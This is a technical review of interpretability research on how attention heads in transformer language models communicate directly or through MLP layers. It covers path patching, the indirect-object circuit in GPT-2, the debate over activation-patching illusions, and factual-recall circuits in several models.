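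The separate increases can also add up to less than the joint increase. If the token's score starts 3 below its competitor's, attention to the token starts at 0.047. The same changes in score raise it to 0.069 through the direct path, 0.130 through the MLP and 0.182 through both, so the separate increases sum to 77% of the joint increase. The direct path accounts for 16% of the joint increase if it is added first and 39% if it is added last.

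Measuring the attention score before the softmax avoids the problem. If the patch affects only the queries or only the keys and the normalisation scale stays fixed, the score is a linear function of the change in the stream. The direct share is then 0.4/1.5, or 27%, in either order and from either starting point. This works for any number of MLPs as long as they are treated as one group. Dividing the MLP part among individual MLPs can still depend on the order, because later MLPs respond to earlier ones.

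Measuring the score at the later head also avoids a complication in pass D, where the heads after the receiver are recomputed and some may compensate for the damage, as the backup name movers do when the regular ones fail. The logit difference shows whether a connection matters to the behaviour, but it is a poor measure of how much each part of that connection contributes.

### Carrying a signal, boosting it or cancelling it

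A signal can have a large effect through an MLP without needing the MLP to reach its destination. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two arrangements of components A, B and C. In mediation, A affects C only through B. In what they call amplification or calibration, A affects C directly, while B also reads from A and boosts or cancels the signal. Replacing the whole output of A or B cannot distinguish these cases, because both components matter in each. Path patching can, because A connects directly to C only in the second case.

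Applied to two heads with an MLP between them, the test compares the change in score with the MLP frozen and with it recomputed:

- If the MLP carries the signal, the direct effect is near zero and almost all of the change depends on the MLP's response.
- If it boosts the signal, both effects are substantial and have the same sign.
- If it cancels the signal, the two effects have opposite signs.

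The last case is easy to misread. Suppose the direct path raises the score by 1.5 and the MLP's response lowers it by 1.1. If attention starts out equal, it rises to 0.818 with the MLPs frozen but only to 0.599 with them recomputed. The frozen run measures the direct path correctly but greatly overstates the earlier head's effect on the later one in the intact model. Percentages are unhelpful here because the direct path's share of the score would be 375%, so the two amounts need to be reported separately.

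In the first worked example, the direct effect is 0.4 and the MLP adds 1.1 with the same sign. By this test the MLP boosts the signal, even though it supplies most of the effect. However, a single score can't distinguish an MLP that writes more of what the head wrote from one that writes something new that happens to push attention the same way. Comparing the change in the MLP's output with Δh gives more information. If the MLP only amplifies, the two should be roughly proportional in the directions that the later head reads. This should hold for every kind of change in the head's output, so it helps to repeat the test with replacement prompts that alter different properties.

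### How the results can mislead

The most basic problem is when a paper's description doesn't make clear whether the MLPs were frozen or recomputed. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), a study of syllogisms, describes "freezing non-targeted activations" to measure direct effects. Taken literally, that includes the MLPs, but Wang and colleagues also use "direct" for effects measured with the MLPs recomputed. The study reports that head 5.8 strongly influences head 11.10. With GPT-2's layer order, there are 64 paths between those heads through the MLPs or around them, and the result could cover all 64 or only the one that skips every MLP.

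Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, apply path patching "only to attention heads and exclude MLPs". This could mean that they freeze the MLPs or just that they don't consider them candidates for the circuit. Their algorithm uses the standard mechanism of Wang and colleagues, which suggests that they recompute the MLPs, but the citation alone is weak evidence because Lu and colleagues cite the same source and freeze them. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, patch a later head's queries and values separately. Their definitions specify what the later head reads but not whether an MLP may have transformed it.

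A reader with the model's weights can sometimes resolve the ambiguity by calculating the direct change in an attention score from the earlier head's old and new outputs, the later head's QK matrix and the normalisation scale. If the reported change is much larger or smaller than this, something other than the direct path contributed.

Another problem is that pass C can give an MLP inputs that never occur together. If the patch changes one duplicate-token head, its output indicates that no name repeats, while the frozen outputs of other heads still indicate a repeat. This matters little on the direct path, where contributions to the score add. But an MLP applies its nonlinearity to the combined input, so its response may be poor evidence of how it behaves on ordinary prompts.

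*An interpretability illusion for activation patching* describes an extreme case on the IOI task. Patching a single direction in an MLP layer's activations can substantially change the model's predictions by activating a normally dormant pathway, but patching the whole layer has no such effect. It is therefore a warning sign if a result disappears when the patch covers more of the same component. Another warning sign is that a neuron's input in pass C falls outside its range on real prompts. Patching together all the heads that carry the same signal makes the mixture less contradictory.

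Averages can hide an effect. If an MLP-mediated path raises the logit difference by 0.8 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.8 on the other half, the mean is zero. MLP-mediated paths are especially prone to this because a neuron's response depends on the rest of the residual stream, so even the sign of the effect can change between prompts. The mean absolute effect, here 0.8, would reveal the problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend measures in which discrepancies can't cancel, such as the average KL divergence between the original and patched output distributions. But Heimersheim and Nanda note that KL divergence also registers changes unrelated to the task.

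They prefer the logit difference for most purposes but warn that it can rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell. Probabilities are harder to compare, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Oh and Demberg selected heads by the relative change in the right answer's probability, which is harder to divide among paths than a change in logits.

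The replacement prompt determines which signals the experiment can detect. Nanda used pairs such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with "Mary gave". These prompts first differ at the name before "gave", which comes after "went". Heads can't attend to later tokens, so previous-token head 2.2 writes the same vector at "went" in both prompts, and patching that vector has no effect along any path. Replacing all three names, as Wang and colleagues do, allows the experiment to detect the connection.

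Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show in GPT-2 small that the result can depend on the replacement. Their prompt is "The organization estimates that", followed by a number and a hyphen, and the model usually continues with a second number. Replacing head 5.6's output with its value for a different first number only lowered the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1% to 88.0%. When they corrupted the input with random noise instead, the probability fell to 82.5%. They suggest that the head helps recognise that the token is a number, which swapping one number for another can't reveal.

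Replacing a head's output with its average over many prompts causes a further problem for MLPs. Suppose a head adds 0 to a ReLU neuron's input on half the prompts and 4 on the other half, and the rest of the input is −3. The neuron then outputs 0 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, for an average of 0.5. But if the head's contribution is replaced with its average of 2, the neuron's input is −1 and it always outputs 0. On the direct path, the head's average output does produce the average change in score.

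### What a report must state

To make a measured connection between two heads interpretable, a report must state:

- the earlier head, the later head, the token position, and whether the patch enters queries, keys or values;
- what happens to the other heads, each MLP and the normalisation scale while the later head's new input is being computed, and what recomputes afterwards;
- the replacement prompts, the direction of patching, and whether all patched paths use the same replacement;
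- the measure, with its spread across prompts or its mean absolute value as well as its mean;
- the effects of the direct path, the MLP response and both together, in the original units, and the order of addition behind any percentage.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) replaces whole head outputs and doesn't isolate paths, but it briefly specifies exactly where the replacement happens and that all other heads, positions and MLPs run unmodified. One control takes the replacement from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and another patches an equal number of random heads outside the circuit.

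*The Key Handoff* (2026), a study of models that combine attention with other kinds of layer, splits an intervention into the part that passes through the heads of one layer and the part that bypasses them, then checks that the two together reproduce the full intervention exactly. The equivalent check for two heads is to add the direct change and the MLPs' responses to the later head's original input. The sum should match the input from a run with recomputed MLPs, apart from rounding error. If it doesn't, a component that should have stayed frozen has changed, or one that should have changed has not.

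## What the indirect object circuit shows about MLPs between heads

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is the most studied circuit of attention heads, so it is a good place to look for MLPs that carry signals between heads. Wang and colleagues focused on the heads and left closer study of the MLPs to others. The evidence about MLPs is mixed and comes from a few of their side experiments and from later work with other aims.

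It also describes a model from 2019. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at the larger GPT-2 medium and again found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits, but not all of these heads attend to the two names. Newer models do the task easily. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct scores 99.9%, with an average logit difference of 5.26. That experiment changed how strongly single heads attend to particular words and did not examine MLPs, so it doesn't show whether GPT-2's routes exist in the newer model.

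### What the 87% figure covers

To test their circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over prompts that use the same template but three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit's 26 heads keep 87% of it.

Every MLP kept running during this test, so the 87% is equally compatible with heads that communicate only through the residual stream and heads that depend on MLPs at every step.

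The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, even about heads. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. A search for weak points also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, leaving their logit differences up to 3.09 apart.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found that the knock-outs can themselves help a circuit reach the right answer. On ordinary IOI prompts, they measured 89.5%, close to the original result. They then inserted "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so that both names appear twice. The logit difference was 2.12 for the model and 2.72 for the circuit. With another sentence about Mary, it was 1.23 for the model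 and 3.17 for the circuit.

The circuit outscored the model because the knock-outs had blocked the routes that carried information about the second "Mary" from the duplicate-token heads. Only the information about the repeated "John" got through, so the circuit suppressed the wrong answer more reliably than the model does. When Nainani and colleagues restored the routes from the second "Mary", the circuit's score fell to 1.62, or 77% of the model's. They did not see this effect on ordinary IOI prompts, where only one name repeats, but the effect shows why a high score doesn't establish that signals take the same paths in the circuit and in the model.

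### Testing the paths with causal scrubbing

Variengien later tested the paths themselves with a stricter method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which treats an explanation of a model as a claim about which activations an experimenter can replace with values from other prompts without changing the model's behaviour. As in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' test, only the paths named in the explanation receive the original prompt. Variengien gave all other paths a prompt with the same template but random names, then compared the resulting logit difference with the intact model's.

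Variengien ran the test twice. The first run allowed MLPs on every path of the circuit. The second allowed only direct interactions between the circuit's heads, but it also changed how information could enter the circuit from the embeddings.

| | MLPs allowed | Direct interactions only |
|---|---|---|
| Between circuit heads | Direct path and any MLPs | Direct path |
| From the embeddings to the name movers' keys and values | Any MLPs | MLP 0 only |
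| From the embeddings to several other inputs, such as the S-inhibition heads' queries | Circuit heads and any MLPs | Any heads and any MLPs |
| Logit difference | 1.854 | 0.831 |
| Share of the original, with standard deviation | 50% ± 57 | 22% ± 64 |

Variengien gave two likely reasons why even the first run falls far short of 87%. First, values from another prompt do more damage than averages because they carry specific wrong information. Second, the scrubbing test selects paths, while the earlier test selected heads and left every connection between them intact. Variengien concluded that the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many other paths matter too.

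### What the drop from 50% to 22% proves

Removing the MLPs between the heads coincided with a 1.02 drop in the logit difference, more than half of what remained in the first run. If nothing else had changed, that would be good evidence that the heads influence each other partly through MLPs.

The drop of 1.02 is unlikely to be due to chance. Variengien reports a standard deviation of 2.127 and a sample of 100, so each average has a standard error of about 0.21. If the runs are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.3, less than a third of the drop. (The same ±2.127 appears for both runs, but the percentages imply about 2.4 for the second, so one of the figures may be a copying error. This hardly affects the result.) The estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.6, or 11–43% of the original logit difference.

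The spread between prompts matters more for interpretation. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the wrong name wins on about a fifth of prompts in the first run and more than a third in the second. Variengien didn't know the cause but suspected that different names trigger different structures in the model. If so, an average share for the MLPs might describe very few prompts.

The changes at the embeddings are harder to allow for, because some probably raise the score and others lower it. The second run lets any head or MLP carry information from the embeddings to the S-inhibition heads' queries and several other inputs. This should help performance, so the drop could understate what the MLPs between heads contribute. But the second run also allows only MLP 0 to process the names before the name movers read them. In the first run, MLPs 1 to 8 could also add information at "Mary"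 for name mover 9.9 to use. Losing that information would lower the score even if no MLP carried a signal from one head to another.

The experiment therefore suggests that MLPs carry some of the influence between heads, but it doesn't measure how much. A cleaner comparison would keep the paths from the embeddings the same in both runs and remove MLPs from one link between heads at a time.

Wang and colleagues also knocked out the MLPs. Removing any one MLP after the first layer had little effect, but removing all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The task therefore depends on the later MLPs, but they could be processing single tokens or writing to the logits instead of connecting heads.

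### A working direction in an MLP that seems to do nothing

The most specific evidence against mediation concerns the link from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals. The token signal identifies the repeated name, and the position signal indicates where it first appeared. They separated the two by patching in outputs from prompts that changed only one of them. The resulting logit difference was close to

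2.31 × position + 0.99 × token,

where each signal is 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and the token signal is 0 if it comes from an unrelated name. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much. The two effects also nearly add, which is weak evidence against an MLP that combines them.

The patching illusion mentioned in the previous section involves the position signal. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the names in the first clause. John gives the drink in both prompts, so the right answer is the same, but the position signal is reversed. Patching that signal from one prompt into the other should push the model towards "John".

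They searched for the signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction in a component's activations along which patching has a chosen effect. They ran it at the final "to", separately on the residual stream after layer 8 and on the neurons of MLP 8. They counted layers from zero, so MLP 8 is the ninth MLP. It comes after all four S-inhibition heads and before all three name movers. They then tested the directions they found on new names and sentence templates.

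| What the patch replaces at the final "to" | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in that stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| One direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that MLP 8 can output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of MLP 8 | −8% | 0.0% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one on average. Patching the single direction in MLP 8 removes almost half the logit difference but rarely changes the answer. Patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly increases the logit difference in favor of the right name.

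### How a dormant pathway can produce the effect

Makelov and colleagues explain the result by splitting the direction into two parts. MLP 8 has 3,072 neurons but outputs a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity don't affect its output. One part of the direction lies in these dimensions. It differs clearly between the two name orders but can't affect later layers. The other part, which they call dormant, can affect the name movers but differs much less between the two orders on real prompts.

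A small example from their work shows how patching joins the two. A network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so it returns x. The first value has no effect on the output, the second is dormant, and the third determines the output.

Running the network on 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and running it on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). We then patch values from the second run into the first, but only along one direction, an equal mixture of the first two hidden values. The first value differs by 4 between the runs, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two values. The hidden values are now (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if it had received a 5, even though the patch didn't change the third value, which normally carries x to the output.

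The measurements in MLP 8 fit this pattern. Makelov and colleagues computed how much the layer writes along the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. This amount depended only weakly on the name order before the patch, but afterward the dependence was strong and reversed. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they also found a direction with an even larger effect, which suggests the effect comes from the layer's place in the network rather than from anything it learned.

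They expect to find similar directions in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream. If they are right, finding a direction in such an MLP that changes the model's behaviour is weak evidence that the MLP mediates the connection, because such a direction can exist even when the signal normally bypasses the layer.

They acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two subspaces that really carry the signal but cancel each other, though they consider this unlikely. In either case, the MLP as a whole passes on little of the position signal in a normal run.

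### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as facts about how a network represents information, and they see no reason to expect activity only in the dimensions that later layers use.

They also argue that removing the ignored part of a direction is a bad test, because it can reject an obviously correct direction. In the small network, the third hidden value plainly carries x. Patching it from the run on 5 into the run on 1 gives 5, but they calculate that patching only the part that can affect the output gives 1.8.

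That calculation depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues use a definition of patching that requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remaining part to that length gives the full 5. The network is a poor test case because it has only one output, so the usable parts of all directions lie along the same line. The rescaled test therefore also gives 5 for the direction that works through the dormant value. This problem doesn't apply to MLP 8, which has 768 outputs. The whole-layer patch doesn't rely on the split.

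Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that the effect is too small. They count how often a patch produces the intended answer, and they interpret a rate of about 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several heads share the position signal, so one component could make a real contribution without changing many answers. This is a fair defence of the logit difference as a measure, and it also means that a success rate near zero can't rule out a modest contribution from an MLP.

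The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues also worked at the final token, and they repeated the search at several points in each layer. A correction in their paper confirms that they count layers from zero, so both groups studied MLP 8. One direction in the stream entering layer 8 produced the intended answer about 11% of the time, compared with 48% for the combined output of that layer's heads and about 70% for the stream leaving the layer. The rate was 4% for the neurons of MLP 8 and about 0% for the inputs and outputs of MLPs in every layer.

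Patching the MLP's input changes only what the MLP receives, so the original signal still reaches the name movers directly. If the position signal acted mainly through MLP 8, changing it at that input should have altered many answers.

### Which links this evidence covers

Only MLP 8 lies between S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10 and name movers 9.6 and 9.9. For these four pairs, replacing all of MLP 8's activity while leaving the heads unchanged approximates the "MLP response only" patch. This replacement increases the logit difference by 8%, which suggests that MLP 8 does not carry the helpful part of the position signal and may slightly cancel it.

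The match isn't exact, because the patch also includes MLP 8's direct effect on the logits and its response to other components that react to the name order. These could hide a small positive contribution to the name movers' queries. Measuring the change in the name movers' attention scores, with everything else frozen, would show whether that contribution exists for these pairs.

Other pairs have more MLPs between them. Signals from heads 7.3 and 7.9 can also pass through MLP 7, and name mover 10.0 can also receive the output of MLP 9. The whole-layer patch doesn't test either route. Earlier in the circuit, eight MLPs lie between duplicate-token head 0.1 and S-inhibition head 8.6. Those links operate at the second "John", while the patch changed MLP 8 only at the final "to". Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the induction heads' output becomes a position signal, so an MLP could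 still be involved. UNPACK ranks these earlier links highly but doesn't separate the direct path from the other paths.

The patch also can't detect a token signal that runs through MLP 8, because both prompts repeat the same name. Variengien's test may instead be less sensitive to a position signal. Each IOI template fixes which name comes first, so replacement prompts with the same template may carry the same position signal as the originals. The scrubbed MLPs would then still supply the right position, and the test would mostly detect the loss of information about particular names.

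The two results are therefore compatible, because the position signal can reach the name movers with almost no contribution from MLP 8 even if MLPs elsewhere carry part of the token signal or connect earlier heads. No experiment described here shows that MLPs play either role, but the evidence against mediation covers only one layer, one token position and one of the two signals.

### Heads that solve the task without MLPs

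Adhikari trained small attention-only models in 2025 that can do the indirect object task, so the task doesn't require MLPs. The one-layer model doesn't need connections between heads either. One of its two heads adds support for both names and the other favours the right name over the wrong one, so their summed output favours the right name.

A second model, with two layers and one head in each, is more relevant because its heads do compose. Adhikari subtracted the first head's output from the inputs to the second head's queries, keys and values, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the queries, 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. These figures suggest that the heads compose mainly through queries and values, although the abstract describes the composition as mainly "query-key". The model has no MLPs or normalisation, so the heads composed through the direct path alone.

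These models had an easier task than GPT-2. There are only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them, so perfect accuracy doesn't require generalising to new names or sentences.

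## Tasks in which an MLP computes something between two heads

The indirect object task only requires a model to choose one of two names and copy it, which attention heads can do alone. But to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to recall a word that isn't in the prompt, and neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone determines that word. Early heads have to bring the parts of the name together, the model then has to turn the name into a sport, and a later head has to move the answer to the end of the prompt.

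### Looking up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced these steps in Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could do the task well for many athletes. Their dataset covers 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model assigns the correct sport a probability above 50%.

Working backwards from the answer, the team replaced each component's direct contribution to the logits at the final token with its value for an athlete in another sport. Only a few components, including several heads, had much effect. The most important head was 16.20, which mostly attends to the last token of the athlete's name. The next five heads rely heavily on what head 16.20 writes at that token.

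Multiplying head 16.20's OV matrix by the unembedding gives a linear classifier for the three sports. Applied to the stream entering layer 16 at the last name token, it picks the right sport for 98% of the athletes. The sport is therefore already present at the name, and head 16.20 only has to move it. Earlier layers put it there in two stages:

- Heads in layers 0 and 1 copy the earlier parts of the name to its last token. Ablating the attention in either layer was catastrophic for recall.
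- MLPs 2 to 6 turn the assembled name into a representation from which the classifier can read the sport.

To test the second stage, the team removed the text before the name and replaced all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages. The classifier was still 85% accurate on the stream after layer 6, and up to 94% accurate when they included more MLPs.

Because Pythia runs heads and MLPs in parallel, 14 MLPs lie between a head in layer 1 and head 16.20, so there are 16,384 paths between them. If we stop after layer 6, there are 32: the direct path and 31 that go through one or more of MLPs 2 to 6. The direct path contributes little by itself. In a follow-up post, Google DeepMind trained a linear classifier on the summed name tokens before those five MLPs had processed them. Its accuracy was about 50% on athletes it hadn't seen, compared with 33% for guessing. It probably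 beat guessing because some names contain a distinctive token.

### Why the direct path can't do the lookup

For athletes with two-token names, the researchers could reduce what the early heads do to adding a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. Head 16.20 acts as a linear map as long as it attends to the name. On the direct path, its "basketball" score is therefore the sum of one number for the first name and one for the surname, apart from the normalisation scale.

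Suppose a linear reader adds 0.5 for "Michael", 0.7 for "Jordan", 0.4 for "Tim" and 0.8 for "Duncan", and that a score above 1 means basketball. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both played basketball, score 1.2 each. But the mixed names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan also score above 1, at 1.3 and 1.1. Swapping the surnames never changes the sum of the two scores, so any linear reader that puts both real players above the threshold must also put at least one of the mixed names above it.

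A single ReLU neuron avoids the problem. If "Michael" and "Jordan" each add 1 to its input and its bias is −1, it outputs 1 for the full name and 0 for either part alone. An early head copies information about the first name to the surname's position, so the neuron receives both.

One test of the real MLPs used swapped surnames. If a layer were linear, its average output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal its average output for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most of the MLPs violated this equality significantly, though not completely.

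### Five MLPs that depend on each other

Google DeepMind tested a simple explanation in which many neurons each respond to a set of names and write the matching facts directly for later heads to read. This would require only one MLP layer. They replaced what one MLP passes to another with its average, while leaving what the later heads read from each MLP unchanged. Performance fell significantly, especially when they cut connections from MLP 2. However, this could also happen if MLP 2 made the same fixed change to every name and the later MLPs depended on that change.

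Another test measured how much of the combining each neuron does itself. For a first name A and a surname B, the team calculated

excess = mean(A and B) − mean(B without A) − mean(A without B) + mean(neither).

The excess is 0 for a quantity that adds up contributions from the two names, and 1 for the "Michael Jordan" neuron above. For each athlete, the team took the increase in excess across each neuron's GeLU, weighted it by the neuron's direct effect on head 16.20, and summed the results. The median sum was only about 23% of the excess in the classifier's score. Many neurons that write to head 16.20 must therefore build on combinations that earlier MLPs have already computed. The calculation involved many subjective choices, but the result held up when the team varied them.

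Some neurons both do this kind of computation and amplify a signal already in their input. One neuron in MLP 5 responds to baseball players, and replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on them from 0.167 to 0.284. The direction it reads from partly matches the direction it writes to, so it boosts an existing baseball signal. But when the team removed the directions carrying that signal from the neuron's input, it still ranked a random baseball player above a random other athlete 83% of the time, compared with 89% before.

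The later MLPs 8, 11 and 13 strongly affect the values that head 16.20 reads, even though a classifier can already identify most athletes' sports by layer 6. The team suspects that these MLPs boost the signal rather than do the lookup. So a large effect doesn't show that an MLP does the lookup, and an MLP with a small effect may still contribute to a lookup spread over several layers. The team isolated the five MLPs that do the lookup but considers its attempt to explain their algorithm mostly a failure.

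### Recalling other kinds of facts

A similar division of labour appears across a wider range of facts. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, taken from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements. One such prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple".

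Heads in the middle and upper layers carry information from the subject to the final token. When Geva and colleagues blocked this attention over several consecutive layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. To see what the subject's representation contained by then, they converted the residual stream at the subject's last token into vocabulary scores. Nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject.

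Geva and colleagues then set the MLP outputs at that position to zero for ten consecutive layers. In GPT-2, doing this in the early layers reduced the share of subject-related tokens by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. The later heads also depended on the enriched representation. When the researchers gave these heads the subject's early-layer representation instead, the attention layers produced the answer up to 50% less often.

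These experiments show that MLPs prepare the information that later heads read, but the experiments don't isolate a path from an earlier head through those MLPs. If the last token of the subject is distinctive enough, an MLP can look up related facts from that token's embedding alone, without using the output of an earlier head.

The later heads also store some of the associations themselves, so they do more than move a finished answer. When an attention layer's output had the answer as its top token, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the OV matrix of at least one head already linked a token of the subject to the answer. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) likewise found that several independent mechanisms add up to produce the right answer, so an MLP lookup may supply only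 part of it.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Some questions require a model to find an intermediate answer first. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin".

To trace the steps, the researchers replaced the MLPs with a transcoder that has 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They kept the attention patterns from the original run, so the heads moved signals between positions as before. In the resulting graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then together activate features that promote "Austin".

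The researchers tested this account by changing the features' activity in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with words that weren't capitals.

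In the most informative experiment, Lindsey and colleagues swapped the intermediate state. They identified "California" features by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt. Then, on the original prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer, although the model also has such a link, which works alongside the two-step route.

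The swap is strong evidence that the intermediate state affects the answer, but it doesn't identify two heads with an MLP between them. The model could look up Texas at the word "Dallas" before any head has moved the signal. Because the graph holds attention patterns fixed, it can't show whether a feature changes where a later head attends. The example is also weak evidence of how common such routes are, since the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

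Studies of heads on two-step questions also leave the role of MLPs untested. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) intervened on heads in 100 cases and found that heads that mainly restore the intermediate answer tend to come before heads that mainly restore the final one, though many heads affect both. MLPs between the two groups could do the second lookup, but the experiment didn't test whether they do. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) describes earlier work in which models found the intermediate answer in early layers but started the second step much later, sometimes too late to succeed. These late attempts may fail because too few MLPs remain to look up the final answer.

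### Freezing MLPs in larger models

Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared frozen and recomputed MLPs in four larger models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. They used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and measured how strongly the model favoured words of refusal over words of compliance as its next token. They replaced the outputs of several attention layers at the position just before the answer with those from the paired prompt, then repeated the patch with selected MLPs frozen at their original outputs. The difference between the two runs is the part of the effect that freezing blocks.

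A separate control on 50 new pairs in three of the models compared freezing later MLPs with freezing the attention outputs in the same layers. The table gives the share of the effect that each intervention blocked, with the models' reasoning mode off. The first column gives results for the two directions of patching separately, while the control combines them.

| Model | Selected MLPs frozen | Control: MLPs frozen | Control: attention frozen |
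|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64%* | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65%, 69% | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma4-12B | 82%, 87% | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19%, 11% | – | – |

*In the other direction, the original patch had no clear effect.

A negative figure means that freezing increased the effect. In all three control models, freezing MLPs blocked significantly more of the effect than freezing attention did, so the result depends on which components in those layers are restored. But the range from 11% to 87% is too wide to suggest a typical value. The choice of layers also matters. The main experiment froze five MLPs in Llama, while the control froze two and patched different attention layers.

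These percentages are measured at the model's output, after a patch that changes whole attention layers and lets the later heads recompute. An MLP can therefore contribute by writing to the logits without influencing another head, so the percentages are not shares of a head-to-head connection.

*A Implies B* (2024) studied connections between heads more closely but did not freeze the MLPs. It gave Mistral-7B and two Gemma-2 models short logic problems that contain all the facts needed to solve them. In one problem, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the facts are the truth values of A, B and D, and the question is about C. In Gemma-2-9B, head 19.11 finds the relevant rule, 23.6 moves that information to the end of the prompt, 26.12 attends to the relevant facts, and 30.9 picks out the answer.

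The full circuit has 13 heads. With all other heads frozen at their values from a prompt with a different question, the circuit kept 94% of the logit difference. Patching single MLPs after the first layer mostly had an effect below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means a complete switch to the other answer. The paper concludes that MLPs are relatively unimportant.

That conclusion doesn't extend to MLPs acting together. The paper counts MLPs as part of the "direct" path between heads, so the connection from 19.11 to 23.6 covers 16 paths. Patching MLPs one at a time can also miss work that several share, as Wang and colleagues showed with knock-outs on the indirect object task.

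Two other recent experiments held attention patterns fixed. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) froze the patterns of later heads, which removed a substantial part of earlier attention layers' influence. This indicates that earlier layers change where later heads attend, but it doesn't separate the direct path from paths through MLPs. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) froze attention patterns and traced MLP features in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. This can show that an MLP feature matters, but it excludes any effect the feature has on a later head's attention pattern.

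### How often heads need an MLP between them

Tasks that only copy or match tokens don't need a lookup between heads. In induction, for example, the later head only has to match the current token against what a previous-token head has copied, and it can do this through the direct path.

A model with MLPs may still use them for such a task. They could amplify the copied signal or convert it into a form that the later head can use more easily. Ablating the earlier head can't show whether the MLPs do this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that removing a head might shift the inputs to an MLP and disrupt its neurons, even if the head has no meaningful role there.

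There is a stronger reason to expect an MLP to mediate between two heads when a task uses stored knowledge, but only if the lookup depends on something an earlier head supplied. The two-token names meet this condition because the lookup requires the first name, which a head supplies. Looking up a fact about a single distinctive token may not require an earlier head. Some tasks fit neither category. For example, completing a year so that it falls after one given earlier requires comparing numbers, and in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* the MLPs again build on each other's outputs.

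The studies of stored knowledge cover Pythia 2.8B, two GPT-family models and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only the Pythia study follows the signal from early heads through MLPs to an identified later head, and it covers only three sports. Weng and colleagues' experiment and *A Implies B* add seven larger models but only two tasks, and neither reports a later head's input both with the MLPs in between frozen and with them recomputed.

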